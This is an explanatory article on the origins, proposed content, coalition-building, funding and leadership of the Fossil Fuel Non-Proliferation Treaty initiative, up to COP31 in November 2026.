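# Origins and coalition-building of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty initiative

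## What is the campaign for a fossil fuel treaty?

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty initiative is an international campaign for a binding treaty that would stop new coal, oil and gas projects and wind down existing production fairly. It launched in September 2020 with a name modeled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and now usually calls itself the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative. Its supporters include city councils, health bodies and national governments. By the campaign's count, thirty national governments were developing such a treaty as of November 2026, but formal negotiations have not begun.

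Campaigners for limits on the most advanced AI systems might study the initiative because they also face producers who profit from what they want to limit. Neither field has a binding international limit on production.

### Limiting extraction instead of emissions

Under most climate policy, a government sets a target for the greenhouse gases released on its territory, then uses taxes, subsidies or standards to get people to burn less fuel. Supply-side climate policy limits how much coal, oil and gas is extracted, for example by refusing licences for new fields or closing mines on a schedule. The difference matters most for exporters. When a Japanese power station burns Australian coal, the emissions go into Japan's national inventory, so Australia can meet its own target and still open another mine.

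Cunningham (2022), in *What Is the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, described how governments usually announce emissions targets at a summit, then go home and approve mines, offshore projects and gas plants. Michael Poland, the initiative's campaign director, told Cunningham that demand and supply are like the two arms of a pair of scissors, and that both are needed to cut. Even sympathetic researchers disagree about how much supply policy can do. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who contributes to the UN's reports on planned fossil fuel production, called it a necessary complement but "not what you lead with". Those reports found that governments were on track to produce more than double the fossil fuels in 2030 that would be consistent with holding warming to 1.5°C. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* still cited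 "more than double" four years later.

The 2015 Paris Agreement, the main global climate treaty, focuses on emissions. Its stated purposes, in the text published by the UK government, are to hold warming well below 2°C while trying for 1.5°C, to help countries adapt, and to bring finance into line with low emissions. It names no fossil fuel and contains no call for any country to extract less of one. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative complains that the words "coal", "oil" and "gas" do not occur in the agreement, which is slightly too strong because the statement of purposes includes the term "greenhouse gas".

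The campaign wants a new treaty to complement the Paris Agreement, not replace it. Gillian Cooper, its political director, called the agreement "our North Star" in Climate Home's *What could a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty look like?*, but described the absence of fossil fuels from it as a "massive omission". In a submission to the UN climate body, the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative (2023) listed several ways existing UN processes could still address fossil fuel supply, including through national climate plans, and also argued for a separate instrument. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative (2025) later described Paris as the minimum that everyone accepts and the new treaty as a route for states willing to go further.

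### What the treaty would do

The proposed treaty has three aims, which the campaign calls pillars. Under "non-proliferation", states would allow no new extraction of coal, oil or gas. Under "equitable phase-out", they would wind down existing production to a level that fits the 1.5°C limit, with wealthy countries going first. Under "just transition", they would support workers, communities and poorer countries that depend on fossil fuels in moving to other sources of energy and income.

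How strict the treaty would be is undecided. Amnesty International (2026), a supporter, words the first pillar rather loosely, as creating the conditions for an end to expansion. *Treaty Options Papers*, a series of briefings by Derler, van Asselt and colleagues for the initiative, sets out legal options ranging from a flat prohibition on new mines and fields to production targets that each country picks for itself, and recommends none of them. A treaty built on self-chosen targets would be much like the Paris Agreement, but with figures for production instead of emissions. Peter Newell, a professor of international relations at the University of Sussex who co-wrote the briefings, told Climate Home that the challenge will be to find enough countries that want a strong treaty before large producers push for a weak one.

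Support for a just transition matters more politically than its place at the end of the list suggests, because a poor producer state that signed up to only the other two aims would give up income and get nothing back. The campaign gives the examples of Nigeria and Ecuador, which it argues drill partly to pay debts to richer countries. Ministers from the bloc have discussed a new fund, but when Climate Home reported on the idea in June 2025, they had not decided who would pay into it, who could draw on it, or whether the money would come as grants or loans.

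### COPs and the consensus rule

The campaign wants a treaty outside the existing climate regime mainly because of how that regime makes decisions. The nearly 200 parties to the UN climate convention meet once a year in a numbered conference of the parties, or COP, such as COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party formally objects. On the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Progress* page, the campaign calls this a veto for any single country and says that wealthy producers have been the ones to use it.

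The record partly supports that complaint. Only two COPs since the first in 1995 have produced outcomes that reflected the need to move away from coal, oil and gas, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate’s coalition of the willing*. At COP26 in 2021, governments called for a phase-down of "unabated" coal power (coal burned without capturing the carbon) and an end to inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. At COP28 in 2023, they called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", but set no binding timetable, according to AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). Many delegations at COP30 wanted some reference to a phase-out, possibly through national roadmaps. The main decision included no such reference, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November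 2025* (2025).

COP31 fits this pattern less well. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) recounts that the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an "Antalya pact" without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance, and that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries objected. The talks closed without an overarching agreement, though governments adopted many narrower items. Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) attributes the failure partly to deep divisions over fossil fuels. This time, the states that wanted stronger language on fossil fuels used the rule. The campaign gave the Europeans no credit for this and accused the EU of demanding the words "fossil fuels" while blocking progress on finance and the just transition.

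Any party can therefore block a decision, but having no decision suits a state that wants to keep producing fossil fuels much better than it suits one that wants production to fall.

Derler and colleagues assess four ways to open negotiations on a new treaty: through the UN General Assembly, under the climate convention, through the UN Environment Assembly, or in a standalone process run by willing states. Cooper objects to the climate convention and the Environment Assembly because both work by consensus. The General Assembly route would require a two-thirds majority and probably take many years. A standalone process avoids these problems, and states negotiated the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions this way.

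A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so the largest producers could stay out. The campaign expects the treaty to put pressure on them anyway. It cites the United States, which never signed the Mine Ban Treaty but, the campaign says, phased out anti-personnel mines anyway. The comparison seems weak for oil, because a government that gives up oil can lose a large part of its budget, while an army that gives up a weapon loses a military option.

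### A campaign, an endorsement, a bloc and a treaty

There was no Fossil Fuel Treaty to sign on 18 November 2026, when Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported in *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı* that thirty countries had signed one. This mistake is common and has four different causes.

The initiative is the campaign organisation and its network of charities, scientists, health professionals, faith groups and cities. It can lobby governments and draft papers for them, but it cannot commit them to anything. An endorsement is a public statement of support for negotiating a treaty and is not binding under international law. The bloc is the group of national governments that say they are developing a treaty together. Their ministers and officials hold meetings, which some other states attend as observers. A treaty in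 force would bind its members, but no fossil fuel treaty is in force yet. The initiative now states that its non-state members and the governments in the bloc do not speak for each other.

The Santa Marta process, a series of conferences on leaving fossil fuels, adds to the confusion. It began in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026 with 57 countries, far more than the bloc contained. The idea came from the bloc, whose ministers agreed in December 2024 to start "a series of dedicated conferences", according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative. But a country can attend without supporting a treaty. The organisers said beforehand that the meeting would not negotiate a fossil fuel treaty, according to IISD's *Coalition of doers urges transition away from fossil fuels*, although some of the states and activists present hoped it would lead to one.

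It helps to put the forms of support on a ladder, from the cheapest to the most binding. The numbers are the campaign's own.

| Rung | Who takes the step | What it commits them to | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter | Individuals and organisations | Nothing beyond the statement | Over 1,095,000 individuals and 4,380 organisations back the bloc |
| Passing a council motion | Cities, provinces and other subnational governments | A political position, with no force in international law | 201 subnational governments back the bloc |
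| A head of government's call | A president or prime minister | A public position that a successor can drop | Several since 2022, Tuvalu's prime minister among the first |
| Joining the bloc | National governments | Taking part in talks and recruiting other states | Thirty governments |
| Adopting a negotiating mandate | A group of states acting together | Opening treaty negotiations with a stated scope | Not yet |
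| Ratifying | Each state, under its own constitution | Legal obligations, once the treaty is in force | Not possible without a treaty text |

Participants have reached the first four stages but not the last two. In April 2025 the campaign counted sixteen countries calling for a mandate. *Participating Nations working towards a Fossil Fuel Treaty* (Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, 2025) reports that officials from the bloc met in Brasília that October to work towards one. Cambodia became the eighteenth supporter in November (Basu, 2025, *COP30*). In November 2026 the group had thirty countries, nearly twice as many as in April 2025, but it had not reached the next stage.

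Some of that delay is deliberate. Climate Home reported in 2025 that the campaign had held off drafting a text partly to avoid the quarrels over single verbs and commas that slow the UN talks. The campaign's published plan has five phases. It describes its current work as the second phase, building the bloc, with the mandate to follow in the third and negotiations in the fourth.

The campaign's next target is the second Santa Marta conference. Colombia and the Netherlands, which hosted the first, announced that it would take place in Tuvalu in 2027, with a preparatory meeting in Ireland. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31* briefing names the conference, due in July, as a place where the bloc can advance a formal mandate. The campaign expects negotiations to take 12 to 24 months. Even if the bloc won its mandate in Tuvalu and talks began immediately, the treaty text would be finished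 between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and countries would still have to ratify it.

### Timeline, 2015 to 2026

The campaign traces its origins to five years before its launch, in the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Our History*.

- 2015: Pacific leaders call in the Suva Declaration for talks on an international moratorium on new fossil fuel extraction.
- August 2017: Academics, analysts and activists issue the Lofoten Declaration, which calls on wealthy producers to lead in ending expansion.
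- October 2018: Peter Newell and Andrew Simms propose a "Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty" in the *Guardian*.
- September 2020: The initiative launches during Climate Week in New York.
- October 2020: Vancouver becomes the first city to endorse a treaty.
- 2022: Vanuatu and then Tuvalu become the first national governments to call for one.
- December 2023: Colombia joins the call at COP28, where governments agree to transition away from fossil fuels.
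- December 2024: The bloc's ministers agree to start a series of conferences outside the UN talks.
- April 2026: Representatives of 57 countries meet in Santa Marta.
- November 2026: Ireland confirms that Colombia, under a new president, has left the Santa Marta coalition.
- November 2026: The campaign's count of the bloc reaches thirty, and COP31 ends days later without an overarching agreement.

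## Where did the idea of a fossil fuel treaty come from?

In 2015, Pacific island governments that feared for their territory asked for talks on halting new fossil fuel projects. Three years later, Andrew Simms and Peter Newell, who were looking for cases in which governments had acted quickly, named such a treaty after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then, most parts of their proposal already existed elsewhere, including a draft treaty.

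### Pacific governments ask for a moratorium

In August 2015, four months before the Paris conference, President Anote Tong of Kiribati called on world leaders to stop opening new coal mines and expanding existing ones. Other Pacific leaders built on his call in September, according to Greenpeace's *Urgent call from Pacific nations for dialogue on coal and climate change*. The Pacific Smaller Island States (2015), a group of seven that includes Kiribati and Tuvalu, asked for a global moratorium on all new coal mines.

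A larger gathering in Fiji that month adopted the Pacific Islands Development Forum's *Suva Declaration on Climate Change* (2015). One of its fourteen requests was for "a new global dialogue" on a moratorium covering "fossil fuel extracting industries", particularly new coal mines. This request covered more fuels than the coal moratorium the smaller group wanted, but it was only for talks.

Xinhua's *Pacific island countries sign declaration on climate change* (2015) reported that only five countries signed the Suva text before the summit closed, while others still had procedures to complete. Greenpeace counted sixteen leaders behind the text, but sixteen is the number of Pacific countries and territories that attended, and some of them sent officials rather than leaders.

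The choice of forum probably helped, because neither Australia, a large coal exporter, nor New Zealand belonged to the Pacific Islands Development Forum, whose creation Fiji had led in 2013. Both belonged to the region's older forum, where they had stopped the islands from taking a joint 1.5°C target to the Paris climate talks, according to The Guardian's *Pacific island nations consider world’s first treaty to ban fossil fuels* (2016).

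After the Paris Agreement, Pacific island states considered a binding treaty among themselves. In *Thinking Globally, Acting Regionally*, Wewerinke (2016) drafted a model Pacific Climate Treaty for a regional network of climate charities. Members would allow no new coal or other fossil fuel mines, help nobody open one elsewhere, close existing mines as soon as practicable and end all fossil fuel subsidies. Wewerinke, a lawyer at the University of the South Pacific, thought a ban was politically impossible in the UN talks in the short run, so she limited membership to Pacific island states, which she believed already had the will. Most of them had few or no mines to close, and the treaty would have been useful mainly as an example to other countries.

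Wewerinke also had a nuclear precedent in mind, the Rarotonga Treaty, through which South Pacific states made their region a nuclear-free zone during the Cold War. She borrowed the treaty's definition of territory.

At a summit in July 2016, the leaders of fourteen countries agreed to consider the draft. Mahendra Kumar, the forum's climate adviser, told The Guardian that they might adopt it in 2018, but they did not.

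### Lofoten and the least developed countries

In 2017 a group of academics, analysts and activists met in Norway's Lofoten Islands and drafted *The Lofoten Declaration*, according to Common Dreams (2019). *The Lofoten Declaration* differs from the Suva text in two ways that shaped the later treaty proposal. It calls for winding down existing production as well as stopping new projects, because the carbon in fields and mines already operating would take the world past safe limits. It also calls for high-income countries that had profited from extraction and caused much of the warming to go first. The declaration includes protection for workers and communities, but it does not propose a treaty.

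Oil Change International's *Hundreds of Global Organisations Demand Supply-Side Action* (2017) announced the Lofoten Declaration on 7 September, backed by more than 220 organisations. That number passed 500 within two years. Tong also signed, so the Pacific and Lofoten demands are linked at least through him.

Campaigners took the declaration to COP23 that November, according to Climate Action Network's *The Lofoten Declaration*. In their closing statement there, the world's 47 least developed countries asked for the next year's Talanoa Dialogue, a round of UN talks on raising climate ambition, to include "managing a phaseout of fossil fuels", according to IISD's *Fossil Fuel Phase-Out and a Just Transition* (2017). Their chair, Gebru Jember Endalew of Ethiopia, used the softer phrase "managing the decline of fossil fuels" in remarks published in EnviroNews Nigeria's *How COP23 highlighted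 climate impacts on vulnerable nations, by LDC group* (2017). The request was one item in a long list of concerns, most of them about money and adaptation. But it now came from a group that included large African and Asian countries, and outsiders could submit papers to the Dialogue.

### An anniversary and a pub

Simms (2025) describes in *Carbon disarmament* how he and Newell came to the idea. In 2018 he was setting up the Rapid Transition Alliance, a network that collects examples of societies changing fast, and was looking for historical cases. He knew that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was about to turn fifty because Scientists for Global Responsibility, a group he later helped run, had campaigned on nuclear weapons. Governments had negotiated that treaty in under three years at the height of the Cold War.

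One evening in a south London pub, Simms and Newell were complaining that the climate treaties did not mention coal, oil or gas, and that a coal company was sponsoring that year's COP in Poland. They wondered why there was no fossil fuel equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Simms writes that they checked and found nothing. They proposed one in the *Guardian* on 23 October 2018.

They must have been checking for that name and structure. The same newspaper had reported on the Pacific draft two years earlier, and Simms acknowledges that people had suggested regional agreements.

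The article appeared two weeks after UN scientists reported on what it would take to hold warming to 1.5°C. Resilience's *We Need a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2018) reproduces all but one paragraph of it. Simms and Newell contrasted the UN report with Britain's approval of fracking and its plans to expand Heathrow airport. They wanted at least a moratorium on expansion in rich countries, and suggested that it "could take the form of" a treaty. Within a week the newspaper printed a letter of support, *To Save The Planet We Need A Treaty*, from McKibben, Klein and colleagues (2018). The signatories included the heads of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth in Britain.

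Newell and Simms also sent the proposal to the Talanoa Dialogue that month. Their submission, *A Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Newell and Simms, 2018), is the first visible connection between the political and academic efforts. The least developed countries had asked for the dialogue to cover a phase-out, and the submission proposed an instrument for one. Newell and Simms cited the Lofoten Declaration in support, but not the Suva Declaration or the Pacific draft.

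### The proposal in detail

*Towards a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty* (Newell and Simms, 2019), published in *Climate Policy* in July 2019, sets out the fullest version of the idea. It starts from the gap between climate promises and extraction. National pledges under the Paris Agreement implied about 3°C of warming by 2100, while demand for coal, oil and gas was still growing. According to one estimate cited in the paper, 80% of reserves must stay unburned even to limit warming to 2°C. New Zealand, France, Belize and Costa Rica had each halted new oil exploration, but no international agreement coordinated or checked these bans.

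The authors then borrow the nuclear treaty's three-part structure.

| Pillar | Duty of states under the 1968 treaty | Duty of states in Newell and Simms's version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Those without nuclear weapons acquire none | Open no new coal, oil or gas reserves |
| Disarmament | The nuclear powers negotiate towards giving up their weapons | Run down existing mines, fields and infrastructure, and reduce demand |
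| Peaceful use | All share civil nuclear technology | Richer states help poorer ones to get clean energy and transport |

The process would begin with a world inventory of fossil fuel reserves, because negotiators cannot share out cuts without knowing what each country holds. Energy ministries would report their reserves to the International Energy Agency or a UN body. Analysts would work out how much of each fuel has to stay in the ground and what it is worth, so that a country giving up oil could compare its sacrifice with that of a country giving up coal. During the talks, governments could use a second public register to list limits they had already adopted.

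Newell and Simms expect cheating to be easier to spot under a fossil fuel treaty than under an emissions treaty. Mines and oil fields are large, few and visible from satellites, and companies already measure their output for tax. They seem right, at least about new projects.

But their nuclear parallel is wrong here. They write that non-proliferation required a stocktake of "who had what weapons", and that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries it out. The agency's inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civil material to make them, and have never counted the warheads of the five recognised nuclear powers. The nuclear treaty works without the kind of inventory that a fossil fuel treaty would need.

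Newell and Simms would decide which countries make cuts first by ranking them on income per head, emissions from burning their own reserves, and total past emissions. The mostly rich members of the OECD would go first, together with Russia. China, India, Brazil and Indonesia would follow on longer timetables, and most other countries later still. A company's fields abroad would count towards its home country's limits, so Shell or Exxon could not avoid those limits by drilling elsewhere.

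Coal might come first, because it emits the most carbon per unit of energy, earns relatively little and matters greatly to the economies of only a few countries. In one proposed sequence, adapted from the economists Paul Collier and Anthony Venables, the United States, Australia and Germany close their mines first, then Russia and Poland, then China and South Africa, and finally Indonesia and India. The first countries would close their mines only if the later ones did not increase production in the meantime.

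Ranking countries by what they burn from their own reserves is odd in a treaty about supply, because Norway and Qatar, which export most of what they extract, would score low. The paper also names no Gulf oil exporter in either of the leading groups, although several are rich enough to belong in the first.

A Global Transition Fund would pay for clean energy in countries that could not afford it. The money would come from fossil fuel subsidies and perhaps a global carbon tax. In the *Guardian*, Simms and Newell had put those subsidies at $10 million a minute, or about $5.3 trillion a year, a figure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Most of that sum is the cost of pollution and warming that fuel taxes fail to cover, which IMF economists count as a subsidy. Governments never collected that money, so they cannot redirect it. The paper also cites an IMF estimate that ending these subsidies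 would raise $2.9 trillion, much of which consumers would have to pay in higher fuel prices.

Newell and Simms have changed their position on whether to pay countries for the oil they leave in the ground. The question matters to governments that depend on oil revenue, because funding for a solar farm is very different from a replacement for that income. In 2018 the pair wanted to "compensate poorer countries for leaving fossil fuels in the ground". In 2019 they ruled out payments for lost revenue, citing Ecuador, which had offered to leave the oil beneath Yasuní national park untouched if other countries covered part of the loss, but had struggled to raise the money. They saw "a fine line" between compensation and what other states might regard as extortion. By 2025 Simms was again writing about compensating poorer countries.

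Newell and Simms made a good forecast of the coalition. They expected support to come first from governments that had already restricted extraction, small island states, the least developed countries, and cities, which could declare themselves fossil-free zones as some had once declared themselves nuclear-free.

### A treaty among producers

Later the same month, nine economists in Norway proposed a supply-side treaty without drawing on nuclear history. *The case for a supply-side climate treaty* (Asheim, Fæhn and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, begins by arguing that limiting either the burning or the extraction of fossil fuels could be enough if an agreement covered all of it. The Paris Agreement limits only burning.

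The usual economic case for limiting both the production and consumption of fossil fuels is based on prices. When some countries burn less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. When some producers extract less, the price rises and other producers extract more. If governments limit both at once, the two price effects work against each other, and increases elsewhere cancel less of the benefit.

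Asheim and colleagues expect that adding a supply treaty would make the Paris Agreement more effective, increase investment in low-carbon technology, provide some insurance in case Paris fails, and make climate policy easier for producers to accept. Producers who cut output together sell less fuel but earn more on each unit, whereas a tax on consumption lowers both their sales and their price. The higher price would hurt importing countries and firms that rely on fossil fuels, and Asheim and colleagues expect resistance from both.

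The economists do not think every country has to join. The University of Oslo's *A producer treaty should complement the Paris Agreement* proposes a treaty between countries that produce coal, oil and gas. Its members would need to produce enough to affect the world price. A treaty among states that extract almost nothing could still stigmatise new drilling, as Wewerinke hoped, but it would not affect that price.

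### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

The nuclear treaty recognises five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, while its other members promise never to acquire one. A literal copy for fossil fuels would let the United States and Saudi Arabia keep pumping while forbidding a poor country that had just discovered gas from starting. Newell and Simms instead want rich producers to stop first.

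They admit that the politics differ. The nuclear treaty suited the most powerful states because they already had the weapons and wanted nobody else to get them, whereas most countries have at least some fossil fuel. They reply that powerful states might still want a treaty, to stop others from taking advantage of the cuts they were already making. This assumes that powerful states were making cuts, but in November 2021, days after returning from COP26, President Biden approved the largest sale of offshore oil and gas leases in American history, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *To Tackle Climate Change, Keep Fossil Fuels in the Ground* (2021).

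A more serious problem is that the nuclear treaty has been weakest in the areas that would matter most for a fossil fuel treaty. Newell and Simms themselves mention slow disarmament, weak enforcement and the ease of withdrawal. If the Lofoten Declaration is right that existing fields and mines already hold too much carbon, a treaty that stopped new producers but left current ones largely alone would not keep warming within 1.5°C.

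Unlike nuclear weapons, fossil fuels are also traded and used every day. Most governments could join the nuclear treaty without shutting anything down, but coal, oil and gas supplied 81% of the world's energy when Newell and Simms were writing.

The Council on Foreign Relations essay, which is sympathetic to the campaign, concedes that the nuclear analogy "seems far-fetched" at first glance and identifies developing countries as the biggest sticking point. It cites Vijaya Ramachandran of the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, who warned that blanket bans on financing fossil fuel projects abroad could entrench poverty while barely reducing emissions. Nigeria, for example, is Africa's largest oil producer and wants to sell its oil while it can, even though rising seas threaten Lagos, its largest city.

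In response, Newell and Simms propose longer timetables for poorer countries and money from the transition fund. The essay counters that rich countries have broken much smaller funding promises, and the proposal does not solve this problem. Newell had a better answer to the charge of extremism. After the International Energy Agency published a path to net zero with no new coal mines and no oil or gas fields beyond those already planned, he told Cunningham that "mainstream international organizations" were making the same demands.

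The main defence of the comparison is that the nuclear treaty is useful as a model for its structure and speed, more than for its effectiveness. Newell soon backed away from the speed argument, accepting in *Towards a Fossil Fuel Treaty* (2021) that a fossil fuel treaty would take longer than three years to negotiate. He also thought that it might not need universal membership, and that willing states could begin without the major producers. In later work with the lawyer Harro van Asselt, which the Rapid Transition Alliance summarised, he judged that the treaty would most likely start as a set of clubs, each covering particular fuels and groups of actors.

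A regional nuclear-free zone, Wewerinke's model, fits this approach better than the 1968 treaty because its members all accept the same ban and can begin without the great powers. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also fits better, since non-nuclear states negotiated it without the nuclear powers. Simms says the fossil fuel campaign has learned from the people who won that treaty.

### What the name gained, and who deserves the credit

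The name helped the campaign's publicity more than its argument. It implied that fossil fuels were dangerous in themselves, that governments could stop their spread and that governments had done something similar before. The fiftieth anniversary of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave newspapers a reason to run the story, and McKibben and colleagues ended their letter by calling for talks to mark it. In a blog post, Sutherland quoted the initiative's early website, which described climate change, "like nuclear weapons", as a major global threat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, the political scientist Charli Carpenter credited the campaign with making the danger clear and presenting climate change as a problem of dependence on fossil fuels.

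It is hard to judge how much of the later growth came from the name. The *Guardian* proposal became a worldwide campaign despite starting with no legal text or government support, while the Pacific draft was never adopted, even though it had articles, commentary and fourteen governments willing to consider it. But besides its name, the *Guardian* proposal had famous supporters, good timing and, before long, professional organisers. Simms gives much of the credit to the campaigning and fundraising of Tzeporah Berman, a Canadian environmentalist.

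Pacific leaders discussed a fossil fuel treaty in 2016, with a complete draft in front of them. The University of Sussex's *Dalai Lama and 100 nobel laureates endorse Sussex academic’s fossil fuel treaty* is therefore wrong to credit Newell, who works there, and Simms with first raising the idea in 2018. The "non-proliferation" label, borrowed from nuclear arms control, also predates 2018. The Australian academics Peter Christoff and Robyn Eckersley gave a conference paper in 2013 subtitled "A coal non-proliferation treaty?".

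Newell and Simms cite that paper and credit both Tong and the Suva Declaration. However, they describe the Suva text as a call for a moratorium on new coal mines and argue that the world needs something broader. The Suva leaders had already asked for talks on all fossil fuel extraction. Newell and Simms added the name for a treaty covering every fuel, the three pillars, and a worked-out scheme for sharing the cuts and the costs. The demand for a moratorium came from the Pacific governments, and Wewerinke and the Pacific climate network produced the first treaty text.

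## Who built the campaign, and whom did it ask to sign first?

Tzeporah Berman used a $2 million award she won in 2019 to turn Simms and Newell's proposal into an organisation. Simms credits her with much of the campaign's growth. Activist groups and a few cities signed up first, followed by Nobel laureates and scientists in 2021. Religious and health leaders backed it in 2022, the year the first national governments called for a treaty.

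### An award for one person

Berman had been campaigning for almost thirty years by then. She started in the early 1990s at a blockade against logging in Canada's ancient rainforests and was arrested there, according to Climate Breakthrough's *Tzeporah Berman*. She later helped negotiate agreements to protect Canadian forests and co-founded the group now called Stand.earth, which persuaded companies to change how they bought timber. In 2016 the government of Alberta, Canada's main oil province, appointed her co-chair of a working group on its oil sands.

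In 2023 she told Triodos Bank that the idea for the campaign came from her time as a government adviser in Canada. Officials were writing a climate plan while approving new licences for oil drilling and fracking, because they thought their job was to limit emissions but not production. She also concluded that one country would struggle to stop producing alone, since every producer wanted to sell the last barrel.

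The money came from Climate Breakthrough, a philanthropic programme that backs individuals. It finds its own candidates instead of accepting applications, according to the Packard Foundation, and it gives winners more money, time and freedom than most grants. Stand.earth puts Berman's award at $2 million. Some later descriptions give $3 million, but that is what the programme paid subsequent winners.

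When Berman won the award, Canada's National Observer reported that it was for strategies that would have a globally significant effect on emissions within five to ten years. She planned to campaign for a treaty and to ask companies to favour firms and regions that had stopped expanding fossil fuel production.

The programme expects some of its winners to fail. Ferguson, one of its representatives, said that if every winner achieved their full ambition, "we haven't taken on enough risk", according to Inside Philanthropy's *Who Is Big Philanthropy Betting on for a Climate Breakthrough?* (2021). The same article counted the launch of the treaty campaign among the winners' "big victories", when no national government had yet called for a treaty. Climate Breakthrough's *The Revolutionary Treaty To End The Fossil Fuel Era* (2023) sets a much harder test, which is that within a decade most fossil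 fuel-producing regions should have committed to cooperating on production cuts and have concrete plans to wind down.

### From Stand.earth to a public launch

Stand.earth, where Berman was international program director, hosted the project for its first few years. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative says it grew out of the Lofoten Declaration and the Global Gas and Oil Network, which already connected campaign groups and academics in rich and poor countries.

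The initiative launched publicly at Climate Week on 25 September 2020, with an online panel announced in Common Dreams' *Fossil Fuel Production Cannot Expand as Part of a Fair Energy Transition*. Work had begun in 2019, and the Windward Fund, an early funder, instead places the launch at that year's Climate Week in New York.

The fifteen speakers included Bill McKibben and Naomi Klein, who had signed the 2018 letter in the *Guardian*, and Gregor Robertson, a former mayor of Vancouver. Hundreds of organisations, companies and individuals had already endorsed the idea, among them 350.org, Friends of the Earth International and Power Shift Africa.

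At the launch, Carroll Muffett of the Center for International Environmental Law said the campaign could grow quickly because people were already trying to stop fracking in their towns or drilling off their coasts, and the treaty would give these separate fights a common demand. According to Trellis' *A new power play*, Rebecca Byrnes, the deputy director, divided the work into three streams: persuading sympathetic governments to champion the idea, supporting local movements, and producing research for both.

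### Who holds the money, and who gives it

In 2023 the campaign moved from Stand.earth to a fiscal sponsor, the Earth Island Institute in California. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages donations for a project without charitable status of its own. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative says that donors' card statements name Earth Island and that gifts are tax-deductible in the United States. Stand.earth says the move suited the campaign's long-term goals.

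The arrangement lets a small campaign operate without setting up its own charity, but makes its finances hard to follow because Earth Island sponsors more than 75 projects. Funders' announcements and US tax filings show only part of them.

The largest visible sum comes from the Waverley Street Foundation, a Californian climate funder. Kindora's *Waverley Street Foundation* lists grants for the campaign of $6 million in 2024 and $5 million in 2025. Grantable's *Earth Island Institute Inc* dates the $5 million to 2024, and its totals imply that the $6 million came in 2023. Both databases draw on tax filings and almost certainly describe the same two grants, totaling $11 million. Grantable also shows a $750,000 transfer from Stand to Earth Island in 2023, possibly the campaign's remaining funds.

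The IKEA Foundation's *Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty* records a grant in January 2024 and lists two sums, €3.48 million and €1.46 million, without explaining them. In November 2025 the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, committed a further $2.5 million for coordination, regional capacity and work with governments.

Excluding the IKEA money, these grants and Berman's award come to $15.5 million, about 70% of it from Waverley. The campaign has thousands of member organisations but appears to depend on a handful of foundations. Most of this money arrived after Vanuatu and Tuvalu had called for a treaty. Cara Pike, a communications adviser to the campaign, told the Windward Fund that funders and civil society groups had been slow to take it seriously.

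Corporate support was slower still. Triodos became the first bank to back the treaty in 2023, four years after Berman's award. In January 2025 Fortescue, an Australian iron ore company, became the first major industrial business to do so, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Fortescue supports global call for a Fossil Fuel Treaty* (2025). But Forrest founded both Fortescue and Minderoo, so Fortescue's endorsement is weak evidence that the campaign has persuaded industry in general.

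### Staff and leaders

The Windward Fund calls the initiative "a global, distributed campaign" and says it is not an organisation. But according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, a steering committee governs it and an "International Support Team" does the daily work.

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Meet Our Global Team*, a list from around 2023, places the team in 27 cities and towns, from Apia in Samoa to Addis Ababa. Several members worked for partner organisations, with one campaigner each from Power Shift Africa, Climate Action Network South Asia, the Indigenous Environmental Network in the United States and a Peruvian climate group. The campaign therefore had people who knew local politics without having to open offices everywhere.

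The team also had treaty experience. Liz Bernstein, a senior adviser, had coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and David Hillman, who advised on British strategy, had worked for its UK arm. Byrnes had advised the least developed countries in the UN climate talks. Gemma Nelson, a Samoan lawyer, had worked with Pacific island delegations in New York on the oceans and plastics negotiations. Small governments often have too few diplomats to follow every negotiation, so the campaign could offer them practical help as well as arguments.

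Berman still chairs the initiative, and Alex Rafalowicz, an Australian-trained lawyer and economist who lives in Bogotá, directs it. In September 2024 the campaign appointed Kumi Naidoo as president, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative (2024). Naidoo, a veteran anti-apartheid activist, had run Greenpeace International and Amnesty International. Susana Muhamad, who had developed Colombia's endorsement of the treaty as environment minister, later became special envoy to governments.

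Naidoo's reputation gave the campaign access to ministers. In March 2025 he met Biman Prasad, Fiji's deputy prime minister and finance minister, according to the Fijian Government's *FFNPT Secretariat President Acknowledges Fiji's Commitment* (2025). The release called Naidoo president of the treaty's "Secretariat", a word that usually means the permanent office of a treaty already in force.

### What the steering committee could deliver

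The committee had 23 members in April 2021, according to the University of Sussex. By late 2025 the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Meet Our Steering Committee* listed 26, including seven of the fifteen people who had spoken at the launch. Few could sign anything on behalf of a government, but most had ties to an organisation or a profession.

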